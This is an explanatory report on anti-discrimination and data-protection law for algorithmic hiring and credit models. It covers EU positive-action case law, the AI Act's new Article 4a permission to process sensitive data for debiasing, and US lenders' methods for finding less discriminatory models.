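*Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000) concerned a professorship in Gothenburg, one of 30 that Sweden had created to increase the number of women professors. The selection board ranked Leif Anderson first on scientific merit but recommended a woman, who then withdrew. The university's head appointed another woman, Elisabet Fogelqvist, although most of the board thought Anderson considerably better qualified. The Court rejected the rule behind the appointment, even if it was limited to a fixed number of posts. It accepted preference based on sex between candidates with equivalent or nearly equivalent merits, subject to an objective assessment of each candidate's situation.

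### Could an employer use a lower threshold for women?

Consider again the employer that interviews men who score at least 70 and women who score at least 65. If a court treated this as positive action, the case law suggests that the employer would need to meet five conditions:

1. National law lets this employer take positive action.
2. Women are under-represented in the job, and the size of the advantage reflects how far.
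3. Sex decides only between candidates with equal or nearly equal qualifications.
4. A person considers each candidate's circumstances and can reverse the result.
5. The measure goes no further than its aim requires.

If the scores measure merit accurately, the two thresholds fail the third condition because a woman with 65 gets an interview while a man with 69 does not, much as in *Abrahamsson*. The thresholds also fail the fourth condition if the software applies them automatically.

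In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) suggest a form of positive action that might be lawful. The employer ranks everyone together and treats scores within a narrow band, say 5 points, as equal. If the last place is between a man with 71 and a woman with 69, the woman gets it unless something about the man's situation outweighs the preference for her. A woman with 65 would not get the place ahead of him because the gap is more than 5 points.

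A model's scores look more precise than they are, so the employer would have to show that a 5-point gap does not reliably indicate a difference in job performance. Bands also require a rule about which candidates to compare. A score of 72 is within 5 points of 69, and 69 is within 5 points of 65, but 72 and 65 are 7 points apart. A court may find the employer's choice of rule arbitrary.

An employer may have more freedom at the interview stage than when it makes the final choice. In *Badeck*, the Court also accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented, because an interview offers an opportunity, not a job. The rule covered only women who met all the requirements of the post, so the judgment does not clearly protect an employer who lowers the requirements for women.

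### Is every fairness correction positive action?

Some legal scholars, including Philipp Hacker in 2018, compare debiasing methods with quotas. The comparison is mathematically sound because, if more men than women in an applicant pool are qualified and the model is accurate but imperfect, a developer can equalize selection rates or error rates only by treating men and women with similar predictions differently. The scholars see no reason to exempt adjustments meant to help women from the limits on positive action merely because software makes the adjustments.

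The case law gives this view some support. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the Court held that an employer did not have to design its pension scheme around the family responsibilities that kept many women from qualifying. An employer who does more than the ban on discrimination requires may therefore need to rely on the permission for positive action. Almost all automated methods lack a saving clause, so few would meet the conditions for that permission.

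*The Neutrality Fallacy* accepts that thresholds and equal selection rates can work as hidden quotas. But it argues that many other corrections only remove a disadvantage that the company had no right to impose. On this view, people who call every correction positive action wrongly assume that the uncorrected system was neutral. That assumption can fail at three points:

- **The data.** Past recruiters may have underrated women. As Kim argues about US law, correcting such records removes an unfair advantage and gives nobody a preference.
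- **The model.** A model trained mostly on men may be less accurate for women. Counting women's records more heavily can fix this without making the model worse for men.
- **The decision rule.** Austria's employment service planned to give less support to jobseekers with either the best or the worst prospects. Sweden used similar predictions to give people with the worst prospects more help. Accurate predictions did not settle which policy was right.

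A Dutch ruling from 2023 supports part of this argument. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm so that people with dark skin or a non-Dutch background appeared as often as other users. The institute said that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had to address the disparity. But the institute's rulings are not binding, and recommending one person's profile takes less from other users than giving one person a job takes from other applicants.

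The argument is strongest for data errors, because an employer can sometimes prove that its records are wrong. It also works for unequal accuracy if the method used to correct it doesn't make anyone else's results worse. For example, if women have a higher rate of a disease, adding copies of their records can make a model overestimate everyone's risk. The argument about decision rules is weaker. Although a policy reflects someone's values, an employer that gives a job to a less qualified woman still has to justify that decision to the man who lost the job.

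Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues go further and call the distinction between avoiding discrimination and positive action artificial. They propose reforming the law to require companies to take active steps against discrimination, but a court that follows *Abrahamsson* still has to make that distinction.

### Reweighing and thresholds under both views

In the earlier reweighing example, past managers accepted 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the weights made both rates 45%. If an independent review of the old applications found that 60 men and 40 women deserved acceptance, the managers' errors would explain only 10 points of the 30-point gap, but reweighing would still remove the whole gap.

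*The Neutrality Fallacy*'s reasoning would treat correcting the records of the 10 women as preventing discrimination. Removing the other 20 points goes further and could count as positive action. Scholars who see debiasing as a quota would object to that part for the same reason, but they would have less reason to object to correcting the 10 records, because it makes the data more accurate. The two sides therefore disagree less about reweighing once the employer has evidence of what went wrong. Correcting only the proven error is the safer option for the employer.

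Group thresholds are harder to defend. Suppose the review shows that biased ratings lower women's scores by 5 points on average. The employer could argue that a woman who scores 65 is as good as a man who scores 70, so the lower threshold restores equal treatment. But some managers rated women fairly, and those women would get 5 extra points only because of their sex. *Test-Achats* suggests that an accurate group average does not justify this. Correcting the ratings and retraining the model would address the same bias without applying a different standard to each sex.

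### The same intervention in the EU and the United States

| Intervention | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing results by sex or race | Discrimination law allows it, but data protection law sets separate conditions | Probably lawful |
| Reweighing to repair a proven error | Probably prevention of discrimination | Uncertain, but the employer has a good argument |
| Reweighing only to equalise selection rates | May be positive action and would then probably fail | Likely to look like racial or sexual balancing |
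| Lower hiring threshold for women | Probably unlawful, except as a tie-breaker with individual review | Unlawful for employment tests and very risky otherwise |
| Using sex to estimate credit risk | Unlawful even if accurate | Probably unlawful even if accurate |

The two jurisdictions reach more similar results than their legal theories would suggest. In both, a man who loses a job to a less qualified woman has a strong claim. The EU has a treaty provision on positive action, but the Court of Justice has interpreted it too narrowly for it to cover most automated corrections.

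The two systems differ more in how they treat a company that does nothing to correct bias. US law limits disparate treatment mostly to intentional discrimination and explicit classification, so a company that deletes race and sex from its model avoids much of that risk. In the EU, the same model can still discriminate directly through a proxy, and the company then has almost no defence. It may also have to justify unequal results to a court, while US agencies are giving up claims based on such results. An EU employer therefore has a stronger legal reason to look for bias in its model and correct it.

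The comparison is least settled for race. US constitutional law is stricter about racial classifications than about sex-based ones. The EU directive on race permits positive action in much the same words as the rules on sex, but the Court's decisions have mostly concerned women's careers. An employer who wants to use ethnic origin as a tie-breaker has to assume that the Court would apply the same limits as it does for sex.

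## When EU data law lets developers process sensitive data to correct bias

An EU employer has good legal reasons to check its hiring model for ethnic bias, but it needs information about people's ethnic origin to do so. The GDPR generally bans processing that information, even for a good purpose. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias, and lawmakers widened that exception in July 2026.

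### What Article 9 covers

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. Processing includes collecting, storing and analysing. EU equality directives protect six characteristics, but only four of them are also special categories (van Bekkum, 2025, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*).

| Protected attribute | Special category under Article 9? |
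|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes |
| Disability | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes |
| Sex | No |
| Age | No |

An employer that compares its model's scores for men and women therefore doesn't need an exception to Article 9. It still needs a lawful basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data, and it may not collect more data than the comparison requires. An employer that checks whether its model underrates Muslim or Roma applicants has to satisfy both articles.

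Van Bekkum gives the example of an algorithm that looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home to get a larger grant. It uses their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' house, which together may reveal their ethnic origin. The example is based on a Dutch audit in which the auditors had no data on ethnic origin, so they tested for bias against other groups. Public statistics on ethnic origin by postcode would probably not have helped, because they describe everyone in an area and not just students with grants.

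### Why consent and the other exceptions fit badly

The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Consent is valid only if people can refuse freely, and job applicants may fear that a refusal will count against them.

Data can be misleading even when people validly consent to provide it. Suppose a tool rejects 60 of 100 Roma applicants and 40% of everyone else, and the employer asks about ethnic origin after announcing the results. If 30 of the 40 successful Roma applicants answer but only 20 of the 60 rejected ones do, the audit will find a 40% rejection rate for Roma applicants (20 out of 50) and no disparity.

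The other exceptions that might apply require an EU or national law that authorises the processing, and van Bekkum knew of no national law that did so for debiasing. Article 9(2)(g), which the AI Act relies on, lets lawmakers create an exception for reasons of "substantial public interest". Such a law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and include specific safeguards.

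### The duty to look for bias and the original permission

The AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it. The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, education and essential services.

Under Article 10(2)(f), these providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. The Act doesn't define bias or specify which measure of fairness to use.

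Article 10(5) originally allowed these providers to process special categories of data when strictly necessary for the task. The provision was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers deleted it six days earlier and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. Van Bekkum's analysis of the old provision is still useful because the new one repeats its conditions almost word for word.

Only providers could use the permission, which van Bekkum identified as one problem. A Greek company might rent its hiring system to a Dutch employer without knowing who applies for jobs there. The employer would know more about the applicants but could not process their ethnic origin to check the results.

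Van Bekkum also read the permission as covering only bias in the datasets. On this reading, a provider could check whether its training data underrate Roma applicants but could not collect ethnic data to look for bias in the finished model. This may be too narrow, because the Act defines testing data as data for independently evaluating a system (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Examining such data for bias could reasonably include running the model on them and comparing the results by group. The wording less easily covers bias that arises only when employers use the tool.

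### The conditions in Article 4a

Article 4a comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Anyone who relies on it must meet all of these conditions:

- The processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
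- Technical measures limit the reuse of the data and keep them secure, and only authorised people have access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

According to van Bekkum, the Court of Justice tests strict necessity by asking whether a less intrusive measure would still be effective, and it expects a precise account of the purpose. A provider should therefore say which bias it is looking for and how, and use as few people's data as it can.

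The number of people depends on the size of the group. Suppose a provider wants to detect a gap between selection rates of 40% for an ethnic minority and 50% for everyone else. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, it needs a random sample of about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/s + p₂(1 − p₂)/(1 − s)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and s is the minority's share of applicants. If the minority makes up 10% of applicants, the provider needs about 2,100 people. If it makes up 1%, the provider needs about 19,000. A company with 50,000 applicants would struggle to justify asking all of them in the first case, but it would have a much better argument for a large sample in the second.

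The condition about other data covers synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Van Bekkum notes that a provider usually needs a sample of real sensitive data to create them, so it may need the permission even if it plans to use only synthetic data later.

Some bias tests don't require data on any real person's ethnic origin. Karvonen and Marks found racial bias in language models by changing the names on CVs. A provider that can test for bias this way has no strict need to ask applicants for their ethnic origin. But changing names would not show whether a model marks people down for their postcode, or whether it predicts job performance less accurately for one group. The provider's records should explain what such a test would miss.

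The ban on access by other parties stops companies from pooling ethnic data to debias their models. It also affects proposals to entrust the data to an independent body or to audit models in encrypted form. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may still receive data, at least in anonymised form, from an organisation that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office.

Meeting these conditions lifts only the ban in Article 9. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including its rule that personal data must be accurate. This rule is difficult to meet for ethnic origin, which means different things in different countries. Scholars disagree about whether people should report it themselves or organisations should classify them by fixed criteria.

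### Two groups of users, one set of conditions

Paragraph 1 of Article 4a keeps the old permission for providers of high-risk systems. Paragraph 2 is new and covers everyone else who provides or uses AI.

| | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models |
| Which biases | Those that Article 10(2)(f) and (g) tell providers to look for and correct | Those likely to cause the same kinds of harm, with no reference to datasets |
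| Duty to debias | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| Conditions | All those listed above | The same |

Paragraph 2 addresses van Bekkum's objection about deployers, so the Dutch employer can now check the Greek company's tool on its own applicants. The dating app Breeze also benefits. It needed ethnic data to make the correction that the Dutch human rights institute called for, but the original permission would not have covered this because dating apps are not high-risk systems.

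Paragraph 2 does not mention datasets, so a deployer may have more freedom than a provider to look for bias that arises in use, even though the provider is usually better able to fix the tool.

The lack of a duty in paragraph 2 matters because Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers of high-risk systems, since the AI Act requires them to look for bias. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, reasons similarly about the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that online platforms' duties to protect minors can be a legal basis for processing personal data, as long as the processing is necessary and proportionate.

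A company that relies on paragraph 2 cannot cite such a duty. It can argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing discrimination, but then it must inform people and let them object. If many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative, which is much the same problem the company could face if it asked for consent.

### Was it right to widen the permission?

In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission justified the change on the grounds that AI systems outside the high-risk list can also discriminate, so their providers and deployers should be able to check them too. The Commission presented the change as making it easier to comply with data protection law. It regarded the whole package as technical and did not prepare an impact assessment. Its draft would also have lowered the standard by requiring only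 that the processing be "necessary".

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported a wider permission in principle. They accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that uncorrected bias may harm more people than the processing needed to correct it. But they asked for tighter limits, and the final text includes most of them.

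| What the authorities asked for | What the final text does |
|---|---|
| Restore "strictly necessary" | Uses it in both paragraphs |
| Limit paragraph 2 to the harms listed in Article 10(2) | Lists the same harms |
| Give examples of systems outside the high-risk list | Mentions tools that score applications for public permits or licences |
| Make clear whether paragraph 2 creates a duty to debias | States that it does not |
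| Cover systems outside the high-risk list only if the risk from bias is serious enough | Sets no separate threshold |

The missing threshold leaves room for abuse. Almost any system that sorts people could have some "negative impact on fundamental rights", so a company that wants ethnic data for another reason could claim to be looking for bias. The strict necessity requirement should rule out many trivial cases, because a small risk rarely justifies an intrusive measure. But the company makes that judgement first, and an authority may never review it.

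*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International and other groups, opposes the wider permission. It argues that sensitive data will become a normal part of AI development. It also warns of an oversight gap, because most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to systems outside the high-risk list and regulators will find it harder to notice misuse.

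The concern about oversight is only partly justified. The joint opinion states that data protection authorities would be the main supervisors of this processing, and their powers do not depend on whether a system is high-risk. A company must also record its reasons for the processing. But these authorities usually have to ask for the records, so they first need some reason to suspect the company.

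EDRi also doubts the value of pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), one of the security measures listed in Article 4a. It cites research in which advanced AI tools easily identified people from such data. The objection is convincing for hiring, because a CV without a name still lists someone's schools, employers and dates, which are often enough to identify them. A provider should therefore not rely on codes alone, and Article 4a also requires other security measures.

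The prediction that sensitive data will become normal in AI development is harder to assess, because the wider permission is only a few months old. The critics also have to account for the drawback of the old rule. The auditors of the Dutch grant algorithm respected people's privacy but could not directly test whether it was biased against any ethnic group. An outright ban protects people from the misuse of their data but also makes biased systems harder to detect.

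### A hiring tool that needs ethnic data

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that scores CVs, and one employer suspects that the tool underrates Roma applicants. The company and the employer could use data on applicants' ethnicity to audit the tool, retrain it or adjust every future decision.

For the audit, paragraph 2 probably allows the employer to ask a sample of applicants about their ethnic origin if it cannot answer its question using fictional CVs. Suppose the employer finds that the tool selects 40% of Roma applicants and 50% of the others. It can keep these figures after deleting the individual answers, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a person from the figures. It can also send the figures, but not the answers, to the software company. The company would then know about the gap but would need its own data to find the cause.

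Both paragraphs cover correction as well as detection, so the company could use data on ethnicity to reweight its training examples and retrain the model. It should keep the data until it has tested the new model, because otherwise it can't tell whether the correction worked. Then it must delete the data.

The company has to delete the weights as well as the column for ethnic origin. In the earlier reweighing example, only accepted women had a weight of 1.5. If the two groups had been ethnic groups, anyone who saw that weight beside a CV would know the applicant's ethnic origin. The company can keep the retrained model, which does not take ethnic origin as an input, but it will need new data and a new justification when it next updates the model.

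The law does not state when a company has "corrected" a bias. If retraining narrows the gap from 10 points to 3, the company might consider the bias corrected or want to continue. It must delete the data by the end of the retention period, even if a gap remains.

Using different score thresholds for Roma and other applicants would require knowing each new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as employers used the tool. The company could delete each answer seconds after the decision, which would arguably satisfy the deletion rule for that person. But it would still be collecting ethnic data indefinitely, under a permission that allows such processing only "exceptionally".

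The deletion rule also suits only corrections that can be finished. A correction that uses ethnicity-based thresholds is never finished, because the tool goes back to its old results as soon as it stops receiving ethnic data. Van Bekkum argues that lawmakers deliberately left continuous monitoring out of the original permission to avoid constant processing of sensitive data. Using the data to adjust each decision would be more intrusive than monitoring.

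The company's one serious reply would be that nothing less intrusive would work. It could argue this if it had evidence about its own tool similar to the admissions data of Lipton and colleagues, in which separate thresholds nearly closed a gap that training methods could barely reduce. It would still have to explain how permanent collection could be exceptional, and no court has considered the question.

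The EDPB notes that Article 22(4) of the GDPR separately prohibits using special categories of data when software makes significant decisions without real human involvement. It allows an exception for substantial public interest, so a company could cite Article 4a here too, but only if Article 4a permits the processing.

### Why permission to process data does not settle the matter

Article 4a is an exception to a data protection rule and does not change the equality directives. A company that follows data protection law when using ethnic data to correct bias in a tool that scores job applicants can still discriminate when it uses the tool.

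| Use | Data law, ethnic origin | Data law, sex | Discrimination law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Allowed under Article 4a's conditions | Allowed with an ordinary lawful basis | Allowed, since nobody gets a different result |
| Retraining | Allowed under the same conditions, then deletion | Allowed with an ordinary lawful basis | Safest if it corrects a proven error |
| Thresholds at every decision | Probably not allowed | Possible with an ordinary lawful basis | Probably unlawful for both attributes |

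When a company retrains a hiring model, Article 4a may let it use sensitive data both to correct records in which past recruiters underrated Roma applicants and to reweigh the training data until Roma and other applicants are selected at the same rate, because the company can describe either as correcting bias. Discrimination law is stricter about the reweighing, since it may count as positive action.

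Discrimination law might also allow a use of sensitive data that Article 4a does not clearly cover. For example, national law on positive action might let an employer use ethnic origin as a tie-breaker between nearly equal candidates, with a person reviewing each case. The employer would need to know the candidates' ethnic origin, but Article 4a is a poor fit because the employer is choosing between people, not repairing an AI system. The employer would probably need explicit consent or a national law that permits the processing.

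Data law does little to stop an employer from using different thresholds for each sex, and discrimination law is the main obstacle. Both are obstacles when the thresholds differ by ethnic origin.

### Using the permission before the duties begin

The 2026 regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

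Providers can already use the permission in paragraph 1 because Article 4a is among the Act's general provisions, which the regulation did not postpone. If the permission had stayed in Article 10, providers would have had to wait for it. According to recital 9 of the regulation, the European Union wants providers to be able to correct bias in preparation for the later duties.

The regulation also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Recital 9 is good evidence that paragraph 1 applies anyway, although recitals only help to interpret a law and do not create rights. On a strict reading, no system is high-risk yet, so paragraph 1 covers nobody. Even then, the provider would lose little, because its tool would count as one of the "other" systems in paragraph 2, with the same conditions.

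Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires a legal basis for processing personal data, is the larger problem. A provider can hardly claim that the AI Act already obliges it to process ethnic data when the duty starts in December 2027. Until then, a private company probably has to rely on its legitimate interests, which gives the people whose data it processes a right to object.

Some providers may never have the duty. If a company lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. The rule may also discourage companies from fixing old tools, because retraining one to remove ethnic bias could count as a significant change and bring all the duties into force for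 that tool. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Official guidance could answer some of these questions. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for procedures to detect and address bias, including proxy discrimination. The Commission and the EDPB have also been preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that an EDPB legal officer said the guidelines would cover bias detection and include concrete examples, and that a final version could follow by the end of 2026.

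Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, expects a pair of reform packages to further change the relationship between the two laws. One is the Digital Omnibus on AI. EDRi fears that the other, on data law, will allow sensitive data to remain in AI training sets where removing them would be disproportionately difficult. That permission would be much broader than Article 4a, because a developer could keep the data without using them to look for bias.

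## How American lenders search for less discriminatory models

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, and for most loans they have done so without knowing any applicant's race. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) examines how they do this through interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. Most lenders try to reduce disparities while withholding data on race and sex from the people who build their models.

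### What lenders may ask

Regulation B forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* gives the exceptions:

- Lenders must ask for this kind of information on many home loans. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires many of them to report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex.
- Lenders covered by a separate reporting rule must ask small businesses about the race, ethnicity and sex of their main owners.
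- Any lender may ask in order to test its own compliance with the law. It has to tell applicants that they don't need to answer, and that the law forbids it to use an answer or a refusal against them.

*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) reports that lenders very rarely use the exception for self-tests. One likely reason is that the answers could help someone sue them.

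The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B, considered lifting the ban several times, and in 2003 it rejected a proposal to do so. It feared that lenders might use the data to discriminate. It also expected that many lenders would not collect the data and that the rest would use inconsistent methods, which would make comparisons unreliable. Banks were the main opponents of the proposal.

### Estimating race from surname and address

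Lenders fill the gap with BISG, which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people of each race live. If r is a race, s a surname and g a neighbourhood, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

The term P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in that neighbourhood. The sum in the denominator covers every race, so the probabilities add up to 100%.

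The following example uses invented numbers and only two groups. The applicant's surname alone suggests that she is probably white, but adding her address makes the other group more likely.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 40% | 60% |
| Members of the group who live in this neighbourhood, per 10,000 nationally | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| BISG estimate | 1.2 / 1.8 = 67% | 0.6 / 1.8 = 33% |

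Multiplying the two figures is correct only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) identifies as a key assumption. This assumption would fail if, for example, Asian Americans with Korean surnames tended to live in different areas from those with Vietnamese surnames.

According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG's overall accuracy is often in the low-to-mid 80% range. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) notes that BISG reportedly works less well for younger people. It can also misclassify a woman who took her husband's surname, because the name then reflects his race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) explains that these errors don't average out if such women differ from other women of their race in the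 outcome researchers are measuring.

Analysts can also introduce error through how they use the probabilities. A common method counts an applicant with a 67% probability of being Black as 0.67 of a Black applicant. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) point out that this works only if race is unrelated to approval among applicants with the same surname and address.

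Suppose 100 applicants all have a 60% probability of being Black and a 40% probability of being white, and that 60 are in fact Black and 40 white. The lender approves 30 of the Black applicants (50%) and 32 of the white applicants (80%). The weighting method counts each of the 62 approvals as 0.6 Black and 0.4 white, which gives both groups an approval rate of 62% and misses the entire 30-point gap.

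The error is usually smaller with real data, but it can still matter. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small business loans in which the estimated approval gap was 1.4 percentage points using BISG weighting and 2.3 points using race estimates from images.

Fisher and colleagues, affiliated with the software company Stratyfy, propose a regression that estimates each group's approval rate from the probabilities. They also leave out the address, since it can affect approval in ways unrelated to race. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, their approach reduced the typical error in the Black-to-white adverse impact ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The method still assumes that surname is unrelated to approval among people of the same race. If Black women with white husbands' surnames had higher approval rates than other Black women, the estimate could still be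 wrong.

Black and colleagues believe that regulators' acceptance of BISG has discouraged lenders from asking people their race even where the law allows it. Lenders also have no comparable method for most other protected attributes, such as disability.

### Checking inputs for proxies

Every interviewee who worked for a lender subject to fair lending law described a team responsible for complying with it. The team usually starts by judging how much harm a model could do, then checks the model's inputs. Some lenders sort variables into three lists: green for those with a clear connection to creditworthiness, yellow for those that need more analysis, and red for those that are banned. Regulators have not said how closely a variable must be related to race or sex to count as a proxy.

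Sharma's proxy test, whose threshold formula appeared earlier, gives lenders a consistent rule. Upstart, which employs Sharma, funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

Because the test checks each range of a feature separately, it can reveal a proxy that an average would hide. In one simulation, a group made up 20% of the population but 91% of the people in one range of a feature. The correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02, so a lender that checked correlations would probably have approved the feature.

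The threshold also depends on the size of the group. If a lender flagged only values that indicated group membership with 95% certainty, a value would have to be 19 times as common among members as among others for a group that made up half of the population, and 614 times as common for a group that made up 3%. Sharma instead uses the same ratio for every group. At a ratio of 19, the threshold for the smaller group falls to 37%, so small groups get the same protection as large ones.

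Estimated race makes proxies harder to detect. Suppose 95% of the people in one range belong to a group, but the estimator gives members a 0.9 probability of belonging and everyone else 0.1. The group's share then appears to be 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but the correction fails for postcodes if the estimate of race uses the applicant's address. This is a serious gap because postcodes are among the most familiar proxies for race.

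Lenders also have to choose the ratio themselves. Sharma suggests using variables the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, as reference points. That would make decisions more consistent, but it would also treat current practice as the standard even where that practice is too lenient.

### Drop-one testing and the wall between teams

After checking the inputs, lenders compare the results of their riskiest models across groups, often using adverse impact ratios. If they find a large gap, most use drop-one testing, in which they remove one input, retrain the model and see whether the gap narrows without much loss of performance. They then restore the input and try the next. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that companies generally try only this or similar changes to the variables.

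Several engineers said that drop-one testing no longer works for complex models. A likely reason is that many inputs overlap. If a lender removes one proxy for race, the retrained model can recover much of the same information from the other inputs.

Many lenders also withhold demographic data from the people who build models, and a separate team tests for disparities. At one firm, the builders could not see the test results, so they might learn that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. One engineer left a company partly because of this separation. A few lenders now let the builders run the tests themselves, once they have finished their best-performing model.

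Another lender gives model builders an automatic bias estimator that reports disparities without showing anyone's race, but it limits how often they can use it. The lender's lawyer feared that someone could run 150 versions of a model and in effect work out the demographic data. That is possible in principle. If two versions differ only in their decision about one applicant, and approving that person raises the measured approval rate for Black applicants, the builder has learned something about that person's race. The limit makes this harder but also restricts the search for a fairer model. Rounding the reported figures would address the same risk and restrict the search less.

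Some lenders go well beyond drop-one testing, building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those whose performance is within 1% to 2% of the best. Others accept no loss of performance. One specialist described modellers who objected to a change of 0.000001 in AUC. Another asked why a lender that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. Executives can also reject a fairer model and take the legal risk of keeping the original.

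The main finding of Black and colleagues is that lenders search for less discriminatory models largely because federal regulators examine them regularly. Participants said these examinations motivated them more than the risk of lawsuits did. But many lenders avoid methods that their own staff consider more effective, because they worry that using demographic data to build a model would legally count as disparate treatment, even if the model never receives the data as an input. Black and colleagues, who follow Kim's analysis, think this reading of the law is too strict. Not every lender accepts it either. One engineer's firm used adversarial training and found it far more effective than drop-one testing.

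The interviews are good evidence of what lenders fear, but weaker evidence of how much that fear harms borrowers. Black and colleagues did not measure disparities under different methods, so the claim that newer methods would work better depends partly on participants' judgement. The sample was not representative and left out smaller lenders and state regulators. Some participants may also have described their employers' practices too favourably.

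The interviews also took place before the CFPB adopted its 2026 rule against disparate-impact liability. The CFPB had already announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias assessments based only on statistical evidence. With less pressure from examinations, lenders may do less of this work now than they described.

### Searching among many models

Lenders can often find a fairer model because many models perform about equally well. Training usually involves some randomness, such as which records the algorithm uses and in what order. Developers also choose the features, the type of model and its settings. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that the resulting models can have the same overall accuracy but make different predictions for the same person.

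Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 80 of each would repay. Two models each reject everyone who would default, along with 20 people who would repay.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women wrongly rejected | 15 | 10 |
| Men wrongly rejected | 5 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Women / men approved | 65 / 75 | 70 / 70 |
| Adverse impact ratio, women to men | 0.87 | 1 |

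A lender that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either model. Choosing model B removes the gap in approvals without reducing accuracy.

To run a larger search, the lender sets a minimum level of performance and trains many blind models with different random starting points, features or settings. It discards those below the minimum, estimates the disparity of each remaining model and picks the one with the lowest disparity. The lender uses demographic data only to compare the finished models.

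Lenders use demographic data only to score candidate models, for legal reasons. Regulation B (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) forbids them to consider race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless another law permits or requires it. A cautious lawyer could argue that training a credit model is part of the transaction. At one firm, the legal and compliance staff approved a search that used demographic data to score candidates because it kept the data separate from training.

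A lender also has to decide when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose stopping when

expected reduction in disparity from one more model ≤ c / b

where c is the cost of training a model and b is the value the lender places on reducing the disparity by one unit. If training costs $500 and the lender values a reduction of one percentage point at $50,000, it should stop once another model would probably reduce the gap by less than 0.01 points. The lender cannot know the expected reduction exactly, so the researchers' algorithm calculates an upper limit that is very likely to hold. The lender could show this result to a court as evidence of a reasonable search.

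In tests on public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. So a lender that only repeats the same training process may gain little from thousands of attempts. It could still find a better model by collecting other data or trying other features.

A lender that compares thousands of models on the same test data may also choose one whose small disparity is partly due to chance. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes an extreme case, a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid and every new applicant. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it.

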